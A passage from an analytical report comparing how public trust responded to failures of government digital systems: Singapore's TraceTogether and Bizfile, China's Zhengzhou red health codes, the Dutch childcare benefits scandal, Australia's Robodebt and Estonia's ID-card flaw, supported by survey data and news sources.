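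The error stemmed from a July 2024 instruction in which the digital ministry told agencies to stop using partly hidden identity numbers in new services, because anyone with simple software can work out the missing digits. ACRA misread this as an instruction to show the numbers in full. Ministers apologised within a week, and a panel led by the head of the civil service published its review in March 2025. The panel faulted both ACRA and the ministry's unclear instructions.

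In both the TraceTogether and Bizfile cases, one part of the government did not know what another was doing, and the public learned of a policy only when something went wrong. The Bizfile exposure was the more serious breach in practice, because strangers saw real identity numbers that no later law could make private again, while the police got nothing useful from TraceTogether. The government corrected the Bizfile error in four days, compared with two months for TraceTogether. This was probably in part because anyone could see the Bizfile error by typing in a name, whereas only officials knew about the police request.

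A few weeks after the panel reported, Ipsos found that 81% of respondents trusted the government to regulate AI. That is hard to reconcile with a collapse of trust, but the question was not about identity numbers, and a single poll cannot show a change. The People's Action Party comfortably won the general election in May 2025, but voters had much besides data protection to consider.

### Why trust stayed high

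The steady polls after the TraceTogether disclosure fit the idea that Singaporeans judge their government largely by results. The disclosure came at a good time for the government. TraceTogether and other digital tools had cut the average contact-tracing time from four days to less than one and a half, and Singapore went on to have almost no community infections for months. In the IPS polls, satisfaction fell quickly when results worsened. People might have been less forgiving if the disclosure had come in October 2021, when there were thousands of cases a day.

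The admission and the law may have helped, but their effect is hard to detect because so little support had been lost. The admission came two months after the minister learned of the problem, in answer to an MP's question, so it was hardly quick. The law followed soon after the matter became public, and it gave the opposition something to support. Singh could criticise the error and still tell people to use the programme, which probably kept TraceTogether from becoming a test of party loyalty.

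The lack of an identifiable victim also mattered. Nobody went to prison or lost a benefit because of TraceTogether data, so reporters had no equivalent of Tammy Dobbs, whose home care Arkansas cut. The AI agents that Singapore has tried out on applications for social assistance could create such a victim by wrongly telling a family that it did not qualify.

Fear of answering honestly is a weaker explanation for the steady polls. Many Singaporeans told pollsters in December 2020 that they doubted the promise, and in October 2021 four in ten did not say they were satisfied with the government's handling of Covid-19. Lack of choice explains much of the uptake. By June 2021, anyone who refused TraceTogether could not enter most workplaces, schools or shopping centres, a penalty serious enough to cast doubt on whether users had consented.

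In August 2021, seven months after the disclosure that police could obtain TraceTogether data, Kang and colleagues asked people whether they would keep using the programme if it became optional. Their intention to do so averaged 5.23 on a scale from 1 to 7. It depended heavily on how useful they thought the programme was and hardly at all on their privacy concerns, although those concerns averaged 4.71, above the midpoint of the scale. The survey comes closer to measuring consent than any enrolment figure, but the analysis included only people who had already joined, so it leaves out those with most reason to refuse.

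## China's health code and the Zhengzhou depositors

In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, used the health code, a phone-based pass, to keep angry bank customers from moving around. This was China's best-known failure of a pandemic system, and unlike the TraceTogether disclosure, it had identifiable victims, many of whom talked to reporters. Officials overrode the software, which, as with TraceTogether, had not broken down.

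### A colour on the phone

In early February 2020, the city government of Hangzhou asked Alibaba, the technology company based there, for a program that would let employees go back to work. It went live within days, and Tencent launched a similar one in Shenzhen. *Decoding China's COVID-19 Health Code Apps* (Zhang 2022) reports that all 31 provincial governments had adopted a version within 39 days. Users didn't have to download a new app because the code ran inside Alipay and WeChat, which most people already used for payments and messages.

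To register, people entered their name, national identity number, address, health and recent travel. The program combined these answers with data from phone companies, public transport and hospitals, and gave each person a coloured QR code. Under the early rules described in Cong's *From Pandemic Control to Data-Driven Governance*, green allowed free movement, yellow meant a week of quarantine and red meant two weeks. A red code turned green after 14 daily reports of normal health in a row. To enter a restaurant or metro station, people often had to scan a poster, which brought up their colour and recorded the visit.

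Unlike TraceTogether, the health code estimated how likely a person was to have caught the virus. Cong points out that such an estimate is almost impossible to disprove. A person with a red code who never falls ill may have been lucky, and nobody outside the system could inspect the data or assumptions behind the colour. Because outsiders could not inspect the system, it is also unclear whether the code counts as AI. Its makers spoke of algorithms and big data, but fixed rules, such as a yellow code for anyone whose phone had been in a certain district, could have determined many of the colours.

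The rules also varied from place to place. Hangzhou's system could draw on a provincial database of "key populations", but the published specifications did not say who was in it. Beijing, Shanghai and Jiangxi province required a face scan, while Hangzhou and Wuhan did not. In the first months, cities often did not accept each other's green codes, so travellers had to obtain several. In October 2021 the legal scholar still counted 15 regional versions without a privacy notice, and some provinces had copied Shanghai's notice.

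The program assigned colours automatically but relied on a great deal of human work, which *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* (Liu 2021) studied through interviews. Officials had a personal reason to prefer too many red codes to too few. *China's Covid-19 health code*, Zhang's article in the South China Morning Post, reported that they feared missing a case could lead to an outbreak or get them fired, and that some people were wrongly flagged. Local staff also used the colour as a threat. According to *Red, Yellow, Green*, community workers in Shenzhen in 2022 warned residents who skipped virus tests that their codes might turn red. The Zhengzhou case showed that a few people could also turn chosen individuals' codes red for no medical reason.

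No law required everyone to have a health code, but in many places people without one could not take a bus, go to school or buy groceries. *Living in the era of codes* calls this arrangement "soft coercion". The authorities also did not need people's consent to collect the data, because Chinese law waives that requirement in a public health emergency. By December 2021 the codes had more than 900 million users, a figure that measures compliance.

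### Why many people welcomed it

Surveys from 2020 nevertheless found wide acceptance. In *Covid-19 contact tracing apps*, Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla report that 80% of 2,201 Chinese respondents to an online survey that June somewhat or strongly accepted contact-tracing apps, among which they counted the health code. Acceptance was 41% in Germany and 39% in the United States. In all three countries, people were more accepting if they thought the apps reduced infections and if they trusted the state. In China, 78% said they trusted government institutions a lot, though the researchers warn that self-censorship probably raised the figure.

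A few weeks later, Utz, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *Apps Against the Spread*, asked 1,019 people in China to rate invented apps that differed in purpose, in the data they collected and in who received it. Between 72% and 80% said they were likely to use them, depending on the purpose. Unlike in the other survey, acceptance in China had little to do with the benefits on offer. The two surveys may have measured different things, since someone can believe strongly that health codes work and still not care which benefit an imaginary app promises, particularly if a shop will refuse entry without it.

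The government could point to results, as China had reported only 209 new cases in the week before the second survey began, while the United States was in the middle of a summer surge. That July, the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, polled 5,928 people, who rated the code's performance 8.49 out of 10 on average. A party newspaper is not a reliable source on a party policy, but the score fits what the foreign researchers found.

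People also compared the code with what had come before it. In the first weeks of the pandemic, some residential districts expelled people who had travelled from Hubei, the worst-hit province, and some villagers dug up roads to keep outsiders away. Chen (2024), in *Building a Panopticon Through Nodal Governance*, analysed 9,533 Weibo posts from three key weeks of that period. Homeowners wanted the guards of their housing estates to keep strangers out, while tenants and migrant workers wanted to get back to their homes and jobs. The code appeared to settle this dispute by applying one test to everybody. Chen argues that inequality tempted the people with least power to accept surveillance that seemed indiscriminate. A migrant worker whom guards had turned away had good reason to prefer the code, but choosing between two restrictions falls well short of consent.

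### Red codes for bank customers

On 18 April 2022 four small rural banks in Henan closed their online services, and customers could no longer withdraw their money. The banks had attracted savers from across China, allegedly by offering much higher interest than the big state banks. One customer from Shandong province had deposited 370,000 yuan (about $55,000), most of it saved from his salary. In late May hundreds of people protested outside the provincial office of the banking regulator in Zhengzhou.

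When more depositors travelled to the city in June, their codes turned red. Chang and Luo (2022), in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*, spoke to people who had left home with green codes that turned red when they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main railway station. Henan had no official risk areas at the time. Police took two of them to a school and told them to go home. Other depositors' codes turned red when they scanned a picture of a Zhengzhou code at home, hundreds of kilometres away.

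Local offices first gave technical or procedural reasons for the red codes. A hotline worker blamed a database error. A district epidemic office said the codes had gone only to visitors who failed to report their arrival three days in advance, but two depositors said they had reported on time. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Slam Gov’t Response to Red Health Code Saga* (2022) reports that two others had travelled with relatives, and only the depositors' codes had changed. A database error is unlikely to have affected only one member of a family.

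Xie reports in *Chinese disciplinary watchdog to investigate after bank protesters flagged as health risk* that the city's discipline inspectors opened an inquiry on 17 June. Five days later, the inspectors announced that 1,317 depositors had received red codes, 446 after arriving and scanning a code in Henan and 871 while they were elsewhere. Feng Xianbin, who ran the social control section of the city's epidemic command, and his deputy, Zhang Linlin, had made the decision and asked two officials and a manager at the city's data company to carry it out. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* lists the penalties: Feng lost his party and government posts, Zhang received a serious party warning and a demotion, and the other three received formal demerits.

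The findings did not cover how epidemic officials had obtained a list of bank customers, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*. A Shanghai lawyer told the magazine that the penalties were internal party discipline and did not settle legal liability. One depositor said that the codes of four relatives registered in her household had also turned red, which seems inconsistent with a total that counted only customers. Buyers of flats in a stalled Zhengzhou housing project had also reported red codes, three days after petitioning the authorities, but the announcement concerned only the bank customers.

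Chinese media criticized the case unusually bluntly. Global Times, a state-run tabloid, wrote that the conduct was suspected of breaking the law, and the business magazine Caixin warned in an editorial that abuse of the system could threaten society. Hashtags about the case drew tens of millions of views on Weibo, according to Hong Kong Free Press. "Uncontrolled power is too frightening," one user wrote. On 24 June a National Health Commission official told a news conference that changing codes for reasons unrelated to the epidemic was strictly prohibited. He cited national rules from January 2021, as Zhang (2022) reported for China Daily in *Authorities adamant that health codes must be used for COVID prevention only*, so the ban was already 17 months old when the Zhengzhou officials ignored it.

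Within weeks, on 7 and 8 July, depositors in several provinces again found their codes red, some with a message that Henan rated their health risk as high. Feng (2022) reports in *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* that one of them, in the Shandong city of Jinan, had stayed at home since a trip to Henan in late June. Zhengzhou's data bureau blamed an overnight system upgrade and said it had fixed the fault by 8 a.m. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) describes a homemaker whose code turned green minutes after she called the city hotline at about that time, which would fit either a repair or a deliberate change. But the known cases were again all depositors, about 400 of whom had planned to arrive in Zhengzhou that Friday. Either a new order or a leftover list from June, reactivated by the upgrade,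 could explain this. People's Daily called for severe punishment, but no comparable list of punished officials followed.

Some depositors still got through. The political scientist Patricia Thornton describes a later protest by several thousand people outside the Zhengzhou branch of the central bank. Local police and men in white shirts beat many of them, and dozens went to hospital.

### Central praise, local blame

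Yang and Zhao expected a government whose legitimacy rests on performance to correct harmful policies quickly, and the June response met that standard. The inquiry finished within ten days of the first national headlines, compared with Singapore's two-month delay over TraceTogether. However, Zhengzhou acted only after the case had spread online, and the July red codes suggest that it had punished people without making the system harder to abuse.

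The response also placed the blame on local government, which people in China already trust less than the central government. In Nicholson and Huang's survey, the central government's lead in trust over city or county government shrank from 18 percentage points to 10 when a list experiment hid individual answers, so part of the usual gap probably exists because people are more careful about what they say about Beijing.

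| Country, summer 2020 | National government | State or regional government |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.52 | 1.73 |
| Germany | 2.56 | 2.61 |
| United States | 3.28 | 2.77 |

Chinese respondents preferred the central government, Americans strongly preferred their state governments, and Germans rated the two levels almost equally. The Chinese difference is small, about a quarter of the typical spread in people's answers, and respondents there rated both levels very highly. Even so, it means a scandal can hurt a city government's standing without hurting the central government's.

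The way China built the health code made that separation easier. Beijing encouraged digital tools but left each city to design its own, and Cong suggests that cities rushed to adopt them partly because the party had just sacked two top officials in Hubei over the early outbreak. Local officials were under intense central pressure to control people's movements, and in the first year the centre barely regulated how they used the tools. When two of these officials went too far, central bodies could truthfully condemn what they had done without discussing the pressure. City districts now install AI systems to meet national targets under much the same division of labour.

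Blaming the red codes on "abuse of power" by two named officials in Zhengzhou also gave users elsewhere less reason to worry, although officials in any city could presumably have misused the codes in the same way. If the public had seen the red codes as the software's mistake, research on algorithmic transference suggests that people might have doubted every other city's code as well. Hu Xijin, the former editor of Global Times, warned that misuse would damage the health code's prestige and public support for epidemic control, and the National Health Commission's official praised the codes while condemning their abuse.

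Some people came to doubt this account. By May 2024 Zhang Linlin had become party secretary of Zhengzhou's culture and tourism bureau. When a local newspaper interviewed her that August, a hashtag about her new post drew more than 75 million views, according to Caixin's *Career Rehabilitation of Punished Chinese Officials Raises Eyebrows* (2024). Some commenters suspected that officials like her take the blame for others and later get their careers back. The former mayor of Zhengzhou, demoted over the deadly 2021 floods, had also returned to a senior provincial post.

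The case's effect on support for health codes is much harder to establish. Nobody seems to have published a survey comparing opinion before and after June 2022. Chen writes that the public gradually turned against the system, and cites the Zhengzhou case and the protests of November 2022. But those protests followed three years of lockdowns and a deadly apartment fire in Urumqi, where many people blamed Covid restrictions for slowing the rescue. Information experiments such as Guo and Kostka's suggest that learning about digital control lowers support for it. Tens of millions of people read that kind of news about Zhengzhou, but it came with an official condemnation, which the experiments did not include and which may have reassured many readers.

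### The end of zero-COVID

On 7 December 2022 the government abandoned its policy of stamping out every outbreak. For nearly three years it had presented the low death rates under that policy as proof that its system of rule protected people better than others did. The change took only days, and the virus swept through a population in which many old people had not had enough vaccine doses. The authorities reported nearly 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks, and some outside estimates exceed a million. Zhao's theory, in which broken promises bring a crisis, predicts a sharp loss of support.

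In *Twisted Tongue*, Yang and Zhu (2025) surveyed 3,314 people in China that December, six months after Zhengzhou. They asked respondents to rate the past three years of Covid policy from 1 (wrong and failed) to 7 (correct and succeeded). Those who had first read an unrelated news item about the planets gave an average of 5.13. On whether to relax the health code, the same group averaged 4.30, just above the midpoint of 4, so as a group they only slightly favoured relaxing it.

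Four other groups read articles from the state news agency, Xinhua. Two read only an article defending the reopening, one based on expert opinion and the other on appeals to unity under Xi Jinping. The other two also read the matching article from the zero-COVID period. In the expert version, the respiratory doctor Zhong Nanshan first said that China would not tolerate the deaths of large numbers of old people from natural infection, and later said that infection with the Omicron variant was not frightening. Reading both expert articles lowered the rating of the policy by 0.16 points, but this drop became statistically uncertain once Yang and Zhu adjusted for factors such as age and income. The other three sets of articles made no clear difference.

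By this measure, an abrupt reversal did little harm to the government's record. But the sample was far from typical, since 43% had at least a four-year degree, compared with about 10% of Chinese internet users, and nearly half earned 8,000 yuan a month or more. The survey also took place in the first weeks of reopening, before most of the deaths were known even to families. Respondents rated the rightfulness of protest at 4.14 out of 7, slightly above the middle, so they were not simply reciting approval. A similar survey in the spring of 2023 would have been a better test of performance legitimacy. People might have blamed the government for the deaths, for the earlier lockdowns, or for neither, if they were mainly relieved that it was over.

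The end of the policy also raised the question of what would happen to the data. Singapore had settled this by law in 2021. China's national privacy law says that organisations should keep personal information no longer than necessary, but the legal scholar Zhang found in 2022 that most provinces and cities had set no time limit and had no rules for erasing it. In March 2023 delegates to the national legislature and its advisory body publicly called for the authorities to scrap the code and delete the records. Some local governments agreed, and the city of Wuxi announced that it had destroyed more than a billion items. Chen finds that the outcome elsewhere remains unclear, and residents of cities that made no announcement cannot find out whether the government still stores records of their movements from 2021.

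### What censorship keeps out of the record

Researchers studying public opinion of the health code have mostly used social media. *Emotional Evaluation of Digital Governance Technologies by Social Media Users* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 545,811 Weibo posts about the code from 2020 to 2022, using software to score their tone from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Posts by ordinary users averaged 0.48 and the comments under them 0.62. The paper describes these scores as neutral to positive, though neutral is the safer reading for the posts. Discussion peaked in the autumn of 2022, when outbreaks and constant testing made the code most burdensome.

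The posts were collected between December 2022 and January 2023, so the sample omits anything that censors or frightened users had already deleted. A post from June 2022 had to survive six months to be counted. If censors remove angry posts more often than calm ones, the average sentiment is too high, and nobody outside the platform and the censorship offices knows by how much. Tone is also a crude measure of support, because a furious post praising the code for catching a careless neighbour and a polite post asking for its abolition could both be misclassified.

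The Zhengzhou case reached the public because state media chose to cover it. They expressed outrage at a provincial city that had broken national rules, on behalf of savers with a sympathetic grievance against failed banks. Before June 2022, dissidents had already said their codes turned red when they tried to attend trials or petition the authorities, and a human rights lawyer had accused officials of using his code to stop him travelling. No inquiry published a finding on those complaints. The official total of 1,317 covers one group of people in one city, and there is no count for the lawyer, the dissidents or the Zhengzhou flat buyers.

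## Failures under elected governments in the Netherlands, Australia, Estonia and South Korea

Failures under elected governments in the Netherlands, Australia, Estonia and South Korea offer a partial test of Huntington's view that elections protect a political system when its leaders fail. The South Korean system was AI, the Dutch one used a model that learned from data, and the Australian and Estonian failures involved no AI. Dutch officials, judges, MPs and reporters have spent years counting the victims of a failed benefits system and still disagree publicly about the total, whereas nobody outside the Chinese government can check the number of red codes.

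### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the account once it knows what a family earned and how much childcare it used. From 2013 the tax office, which then paid the benefit, used a model trained on past cases to score each application from 0 to 1 for its risk of containing errors. Among other things, not having Dutch citizenship raised an applicant's score. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand without knowing what had raised their scores.

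Most of the harm came after the check, because the tax office treated the benefit as all or nothing. A family that had received €10,000 for the year but could not prove it had paid its own €300 share might have to repay all of it. Parents whom the tax office accused of intent or gross negligence could not repay in instalments. Some cases began without the model, when investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped payments to all its customers. A more accurate model would not have prevented the scandal, though a high score may have made officials less willing to believe a parent.

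A parliamentary inquiry reported on the damage in 2024. According to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019, marriages broke up and people lost their homes. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, but that figure does not show how many removals the debts caused.

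Parents could always appeal to the courts, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, wrote that the office had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. Reporters and two MPs, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and in 2019 ministers conceded that some parents had suffered an injustice. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an "unprecedented injustice" and criticised ministers, parliament and the courts. The usual estimate at the time was that about 26,000 parents had been wronged. On 15 January 2021 the cabinet of Prime Minister Mark Rutte resigned, though it stayed on as caretaker for almost a year.

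### Slow compensation

In December 2020 the government promised every victim at least €30,000. Five years later it had recognised 43,753 victims and spent about €6.9 billion on the whole operation, according to the finance ministry's answers to MPs in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Victims received an average of about €40,400 after a full review. The full review also recognised 14,805 parents whom the quick first check had turned away.

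Parents can go to court when the agency handling their claims takes too long. By the end of 2025, judges had ordered the agency 17,937 times to decide by a set date, and it had missed that date 14,083 times, nearly four in five.

The ministry aims to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027. *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) reported in September that this deadline was at risk, because a foundation that handles claims for additional damage was settling about 300 a month and needed to settle at least 675. Palmen, the junior minister who told parliament this, was the lawyer whose advice the tax office had ignored. In November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to a victim's children. A week later Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, MPs from three parties, questioned the government about the ruling in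 *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

The ministry may have made the delays worse by recognising too many parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises reporting by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. They said that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and that help for the real victims took longer as a result. If the sources are right, fewer than 24,000 of the recognised parents were victims, which is close to the original estimate of 26,000. In July 2026, Palmen wrote in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) that the reports had rightly raised questions in parliament.

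### What Dutch people said about trust

The inquiry warned in 2024 that "a government that does not see people loses trust". At the height of the scandal, on 14 January 2021, the day before the cabinet resigned, 51% of respondents in *Onderzoek* (Kester, 2021) had a lot or a fair amount of confidence that it was doing its job well. After the resignation, *Aftreden kabinet Rutte III* (Lubbe, 2021) found that 64% had little confidence in the cabinet's plans to prevent a repeat. Dozens of respondents used the same phrase, "first see, then believe".

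Kanne and Driessen (2021, *Vertrouwen in overheid na drie grote kwesties*) asked 1,448 people at the start of March how three affairs had influenced their trust in the government. 71% said the benefits scandal had a negative influence, compared with 51% for earthquake damage from gas drilling in Groningen and 36% for the handling of Covid-19. But trust in MPs had risen from 43% in February 2018 to 49%, and trust in ministers had risen from 45% to 49%.

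Both results can be right. Trust had risen early in the pandemic, as it often does in a crisis, and it might have been higher without the scandal. People also find it hard to say how much they would trust the government if the scandal had not happened, so many of the 71% may only have been expressing anger. The same question asked after a failed AI system would probably exaggerate the loss of trust.

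Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in Parliament at 10-year low* reports that 58% of people trusted parliament in the last quarter of 2020, most of which came before the committee's report. Trust fell to 53% in the first quarter of 2021, when the government resigned, and then much further, to 41%, in the second quarter, after the election.

In March, two months after the government resigned over the scandal, the four coalition parties gained two seats between them. Ipsos' *Prinsjesdagrapport 2021* (2021) recounts that a photographer then captured a memo from the coalition talks with the words "position elsewhere" next to Omtzigt's name. Rutte denied having discussed him, but official notes then showed that he had. The row was about the prime minister's honesty, but Omtzigt was also one of the MPs who had exposed the scandal, so the fall cannot be divided neatly between the row and the scandal.

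In June 2021, *Burgerperspectieven 2021* (Miltenburg, Den Ridder and colleagues, 2021) reported a sharp fall in political trust, which people often put down to the same mixture of causes, the stalled talks and the political aftermath of the scandal. The same people had become less pessimistic about the direction of the country and more optimistic about the economy, which counts against the idea that trust simply follows results.

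By September, six in ten respondents to a poll reported by DutchNews.nl (2021) had no confidence in the caretaker cabinet. In the same poll, 72% said that the length of the coalition talks had damaged their confidence in national politics, and housing, healthcare and the benefits scandal were other major concerns. Snel, Engbersen and colleagues, in *Een longitudinale studie naar het afgenomen vertrouwen gedurende de coronapandemie*, found that trust in the government fell from 69% to 29% in the first year and a half of the pandemic. A rise in trust at the start of a crisis usually fades, so some of this fall would have happened without any scandal.

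### Who lost trust and who kept it

The table compares institutions using yearly figures from Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012*. The last column comes from *Fiscale Monitor 2025* (2025), a survey by the tax office (Belastingdienst) in which taxpayers rate the office from 1 to 10.

| Year | Trust parliament | Trust politicians | Trust civil servants | Taxpayers' rating of the tax office |
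|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 46.3% | 6.60 |
| 2020 | 53.2% | 39.7% | 49.7% | 6.45 |
| 2021 | 42.4% | 33.3% | 46.2% | 6.08 |
| 2022 | 30.4% | 23.8% | 42.5% | 6.12 |
| 2023 | 29.0% | 23.8% | 44.0% | 5.92 |
| 2024 | 31.3% | 25.1% | 47.4% | 6.24 |
| 2025 | 24.6% | 21.2% | 47.1% | 6.44 |

By 2024 people trusted civil servants, who had run the benefits system, slightly more than before the scandal. Trust in the tax office fell until 2023 and had almost recovered by 2025. Parliament, whose members had uncovered the scandal, lost far more trust and didn't recover. It was at least partly to blame, because it had written the law and failed to notice its effects for years.

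The courts fared best, with about 77% of people trusting the judiciary in 2022, although judges had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. NL Times' *Confidence in Dutch parliament fell sharply during second Covid year* (2022) reports that trust in judges rose or stayed the same in 2021. People seem to have been angrier at politicians in general than at the institutions that made each mistake.

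The *Fiscale Monitor 2022* from the tax office (Belastingdienst) found that citizens' sense of being treated fairly and respectfully had fallen in 2020 and hardly recovered two years later. The *Fiscale monitor 2023* from the benefits agency (Dienst Toeslagen) surveyed benefit recipients and the organisations that help them. The agency's average rating fell from 6.72 in 2019 to 6.27 in 2021 and was 6.30 in 2023. It had been lower in 2014 and 2015, long before most people had heard of the scandal. Only a small share of recipients were victims, so the average can hide their complete loss of trust.

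The Dutch figures therefore give Huntington only partial support. Easton's diffuse support seems to have survived best in the courts and the civil service, where people think least about party politics. *Belangrijkste bevindingen rapport Veelstemmig* (2026), a University of Amsterdam study of the 2025 election, reports that satisfaction with the way democracy works fell from 69% in 2021 to 56% in 2025, while trust in parliament fell further, from 50% to 19%. The study's figures for parliament differ from the official ones because it surveys voters around elections.

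Replacing the leaders did not restore trust for long. The Netherlands held elections in 2021, 2023 and 2025. According to DutchNews.nl's *Trust in Dutch politicians and parliament falls to record low*, trust in politics rose briefly when a new right-wing cabinet took office in 2024 but fell back within about a year. That cabinet then collapsed. By 2025, survey answers about parliament reflected years of such events, including disputes over asylum and farming, so it would be wrong to attribute the 24.6% to a risk-scoring model.

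SCP, the Dutch government's social research institute, concluded in its 2024 chapter *Ervaren overheidsfunctioneren als verklaring voor groepsverschillen in vertrouwen* that better government performance is neither a quick remedy for distrust nor a guarantee of trust, though it probably helps legitimacy in the long run. A government that relies on performance legitimacy would need that benefit sooner.

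The Dutch scandal had clearer effects on the state's other algorithms than on the public's attitude to tax. Taxpayers' moral commitment to paying stayed fairly stable, but the government opened a public register of its algorithms in 2022 and asked the data protection authority to coordinate their supervision. The scandal had also taught reporters and MPs what to look for. In 2023, journalists reported that the student finance agency had disproportionately accused students from migrant families of fraud. The agency stopped using its selection method, and the government later apologised and promised refunds. Courts had begun to act before the scandal peaked. In February 2020, a court in The Hague banned SyRI, a system that combined data from many agencies to look for welfare fraud, because it violated the right to privacy.

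### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian programme that recovered supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Benefit recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office knew only what they had earned over a year. The programme, which used arithmetic rather than AI, divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

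Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her income averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The program compared that average with the zero she had reported and calculated that the state had overpaid her. She had to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years earlier, and if she could not, she received a debt notice.

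Government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The programme began in 2015 anyway and expanded the next year, sending up to 20,000 letters a week. Complaints became national news around the turn of 2017, but ministers defended the programme for almost three more years. In November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case, the government stopped relying on averages alone and conceded that the debt at issue in the case was unlawful.

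In May 2020 the Australian government promised to refund A$721 million. Later that year it settled a class action brought by victims, agreeing to pay A$112 million in compensation on top of the refunds and to cancel other debts. By then the prime minister, Scott Morrison, had apologised in parliament for any hurt the programme had caused, but nobody in government had yet had to explain under oath how it began.

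The Labor Party, then in opposition, promised a Royal Commission, an independent inquiry with the power to compel witnesses, into Robodebt and set one up after winning the 2022 election. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Its 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and described how officials had hidden the legal problem. The commissioner referred several people for possible civil or criminal action. Evidence from the inquiry helped victims reopen their claim, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

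An effect on general trust is much harder to see in Australia than in the Netherlands, because the Australian Election Study surveys voters only after each federal election. About a quarter of voters thought that people in government could be trusted both in 2016, just before the programme expanded, and in 2019, six months before the government conceded. About three in ten did in 2022, but that survey came after the pandemic and just after a change of government. Trust was already very low in 2016, so it had little room to fall. Voters also re-elected the responsible government in 2019, when the scandal had been in the news for more than two years.

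There is better evidence on whether the distrust spread to other state systems. Smith, Gillespie and colleagues (2026), in *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services*, studied Revenue NSW, which collects fines and taxes for New South Wales. The agency used automated orders to take unpaid fines directly from people's bank accounts, and the number of orders rose from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018. Only 2% of them succeeded. The program did not account for whether a debtor was vulnerable, complaints multiplied, and the state ombudsman found that removing human judgement from the process was unlawful.

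Robodebt, a federal scheme, added to the suspicion of Revenue NSW, a state agency. But in 2018 the agency introduced an AI system that people came to accept. The system compared debtors with people the agency already knew to be vulnerable, using more than 20 attributes such as age, address and type of offence. It excluded likely matches from the automatic orders, and a case worker then contacted them to discuss alternatives to paying. In 2021 the state government named the system an example of trustworthy AI.

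Smith and colleagues attribute the acceptance partly to honesty, thorough testing and human discretion. The agency had a person make the final decision, a safeguard that removed algorithmic transference in the American experiments. Another reason may be that the AI could only spare people an automatic seizure, so few of those it picked out had cause to complain. The researchers interviewed people who built, ran or oversaw the system and people who represent affected citizens, but not a sample of debtors, so the study documents acceptance mainly among organisations. It does show that one failure need not block later AI in the same country, even in debt collection.

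### The flaw in Estonia's identity cards

Estonia requires its residents to hold an identity card with a chip. The chip stores secret keys that let the holder log in to public services, sign contracts and vote online. Almost every online service in the country depends on the card, although it is not AI and does not make decisions about people.

On 30 August 2017 an international group of researchers told the Estonian authorities that the chips in Estonian ID cards, made by the German company Infineon, generated keys in a predictable way. Anyone with enough computing power could work out a card's secret key from its public key, which is meant to be visible, and impersonate the holder. The flaw affected about 750,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people. Officials estimated that an attack would cost tens of thousands of euros per card, and they knew of no attempts.

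The government announced the problem on 5 September, six days after hearing of it and before it had a solution. It also closed the public database of keys, which made an attack harder. The announcement was a risk for Prime Minister Jüri Ratas, because online voting for local elections would open a month later. Some politicians wanted to cancel the online voting, but the electoral authorities went ahead with it.

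From the end of October, people could replace the faulty certificates, the files that make the keys usable, on their own computers or at a police office. So many tried at once that the system slowed down and queues formed. On the night of 3 November, after details of the flaw had become public elsewhere, the government suspended the certificates on all affected cards not yet updated. Doctors and others who needed their cards for work had priority. The remaining holders had until the end of March 2018 to update, or could use a separate login on their phones.

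The rate of online voting afterwards is the best evidence of people's trust. In the October 2017 local elections, a month after the announcement and before the repair was available, 32% of voters cast their ballots online, up from 21% in the previous local elections in 2013. The share rose to 44% in the 2019 parliamentary election and to just over half in 2023.

These figures come closer to measuring consent than uptake figures usually do. The flaw had been front-page news for weeks, so voters could easily have known about it, and anyone who was worried could easily vote on paper instead. Those who still voted online had the knowledge and freedom that consent requires, even if few understood the mathematics. Singaporeans had no such easy alternative to TraceTogether once it became compulsory.

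Online voting was already growing, however, and might have grown faster without the flaw. Supporters of the nationalist party EKRE distrusted online voting, but their leaders had attacked it before 2017, and the party's losses to online votes in 2023 gave them another reason to distrust it. Estonians' scepticism about AI in government suggests that an honest response to one failure did not win the state general public consent to use AI.

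The authorities found no victims, so there was little for anyone to seek redress for. The state claimed more than €150 million from Gemalto, the company that supplied the cards, which had not warned Estonia about the flaw. They settled in 2021 for €2.2 million.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

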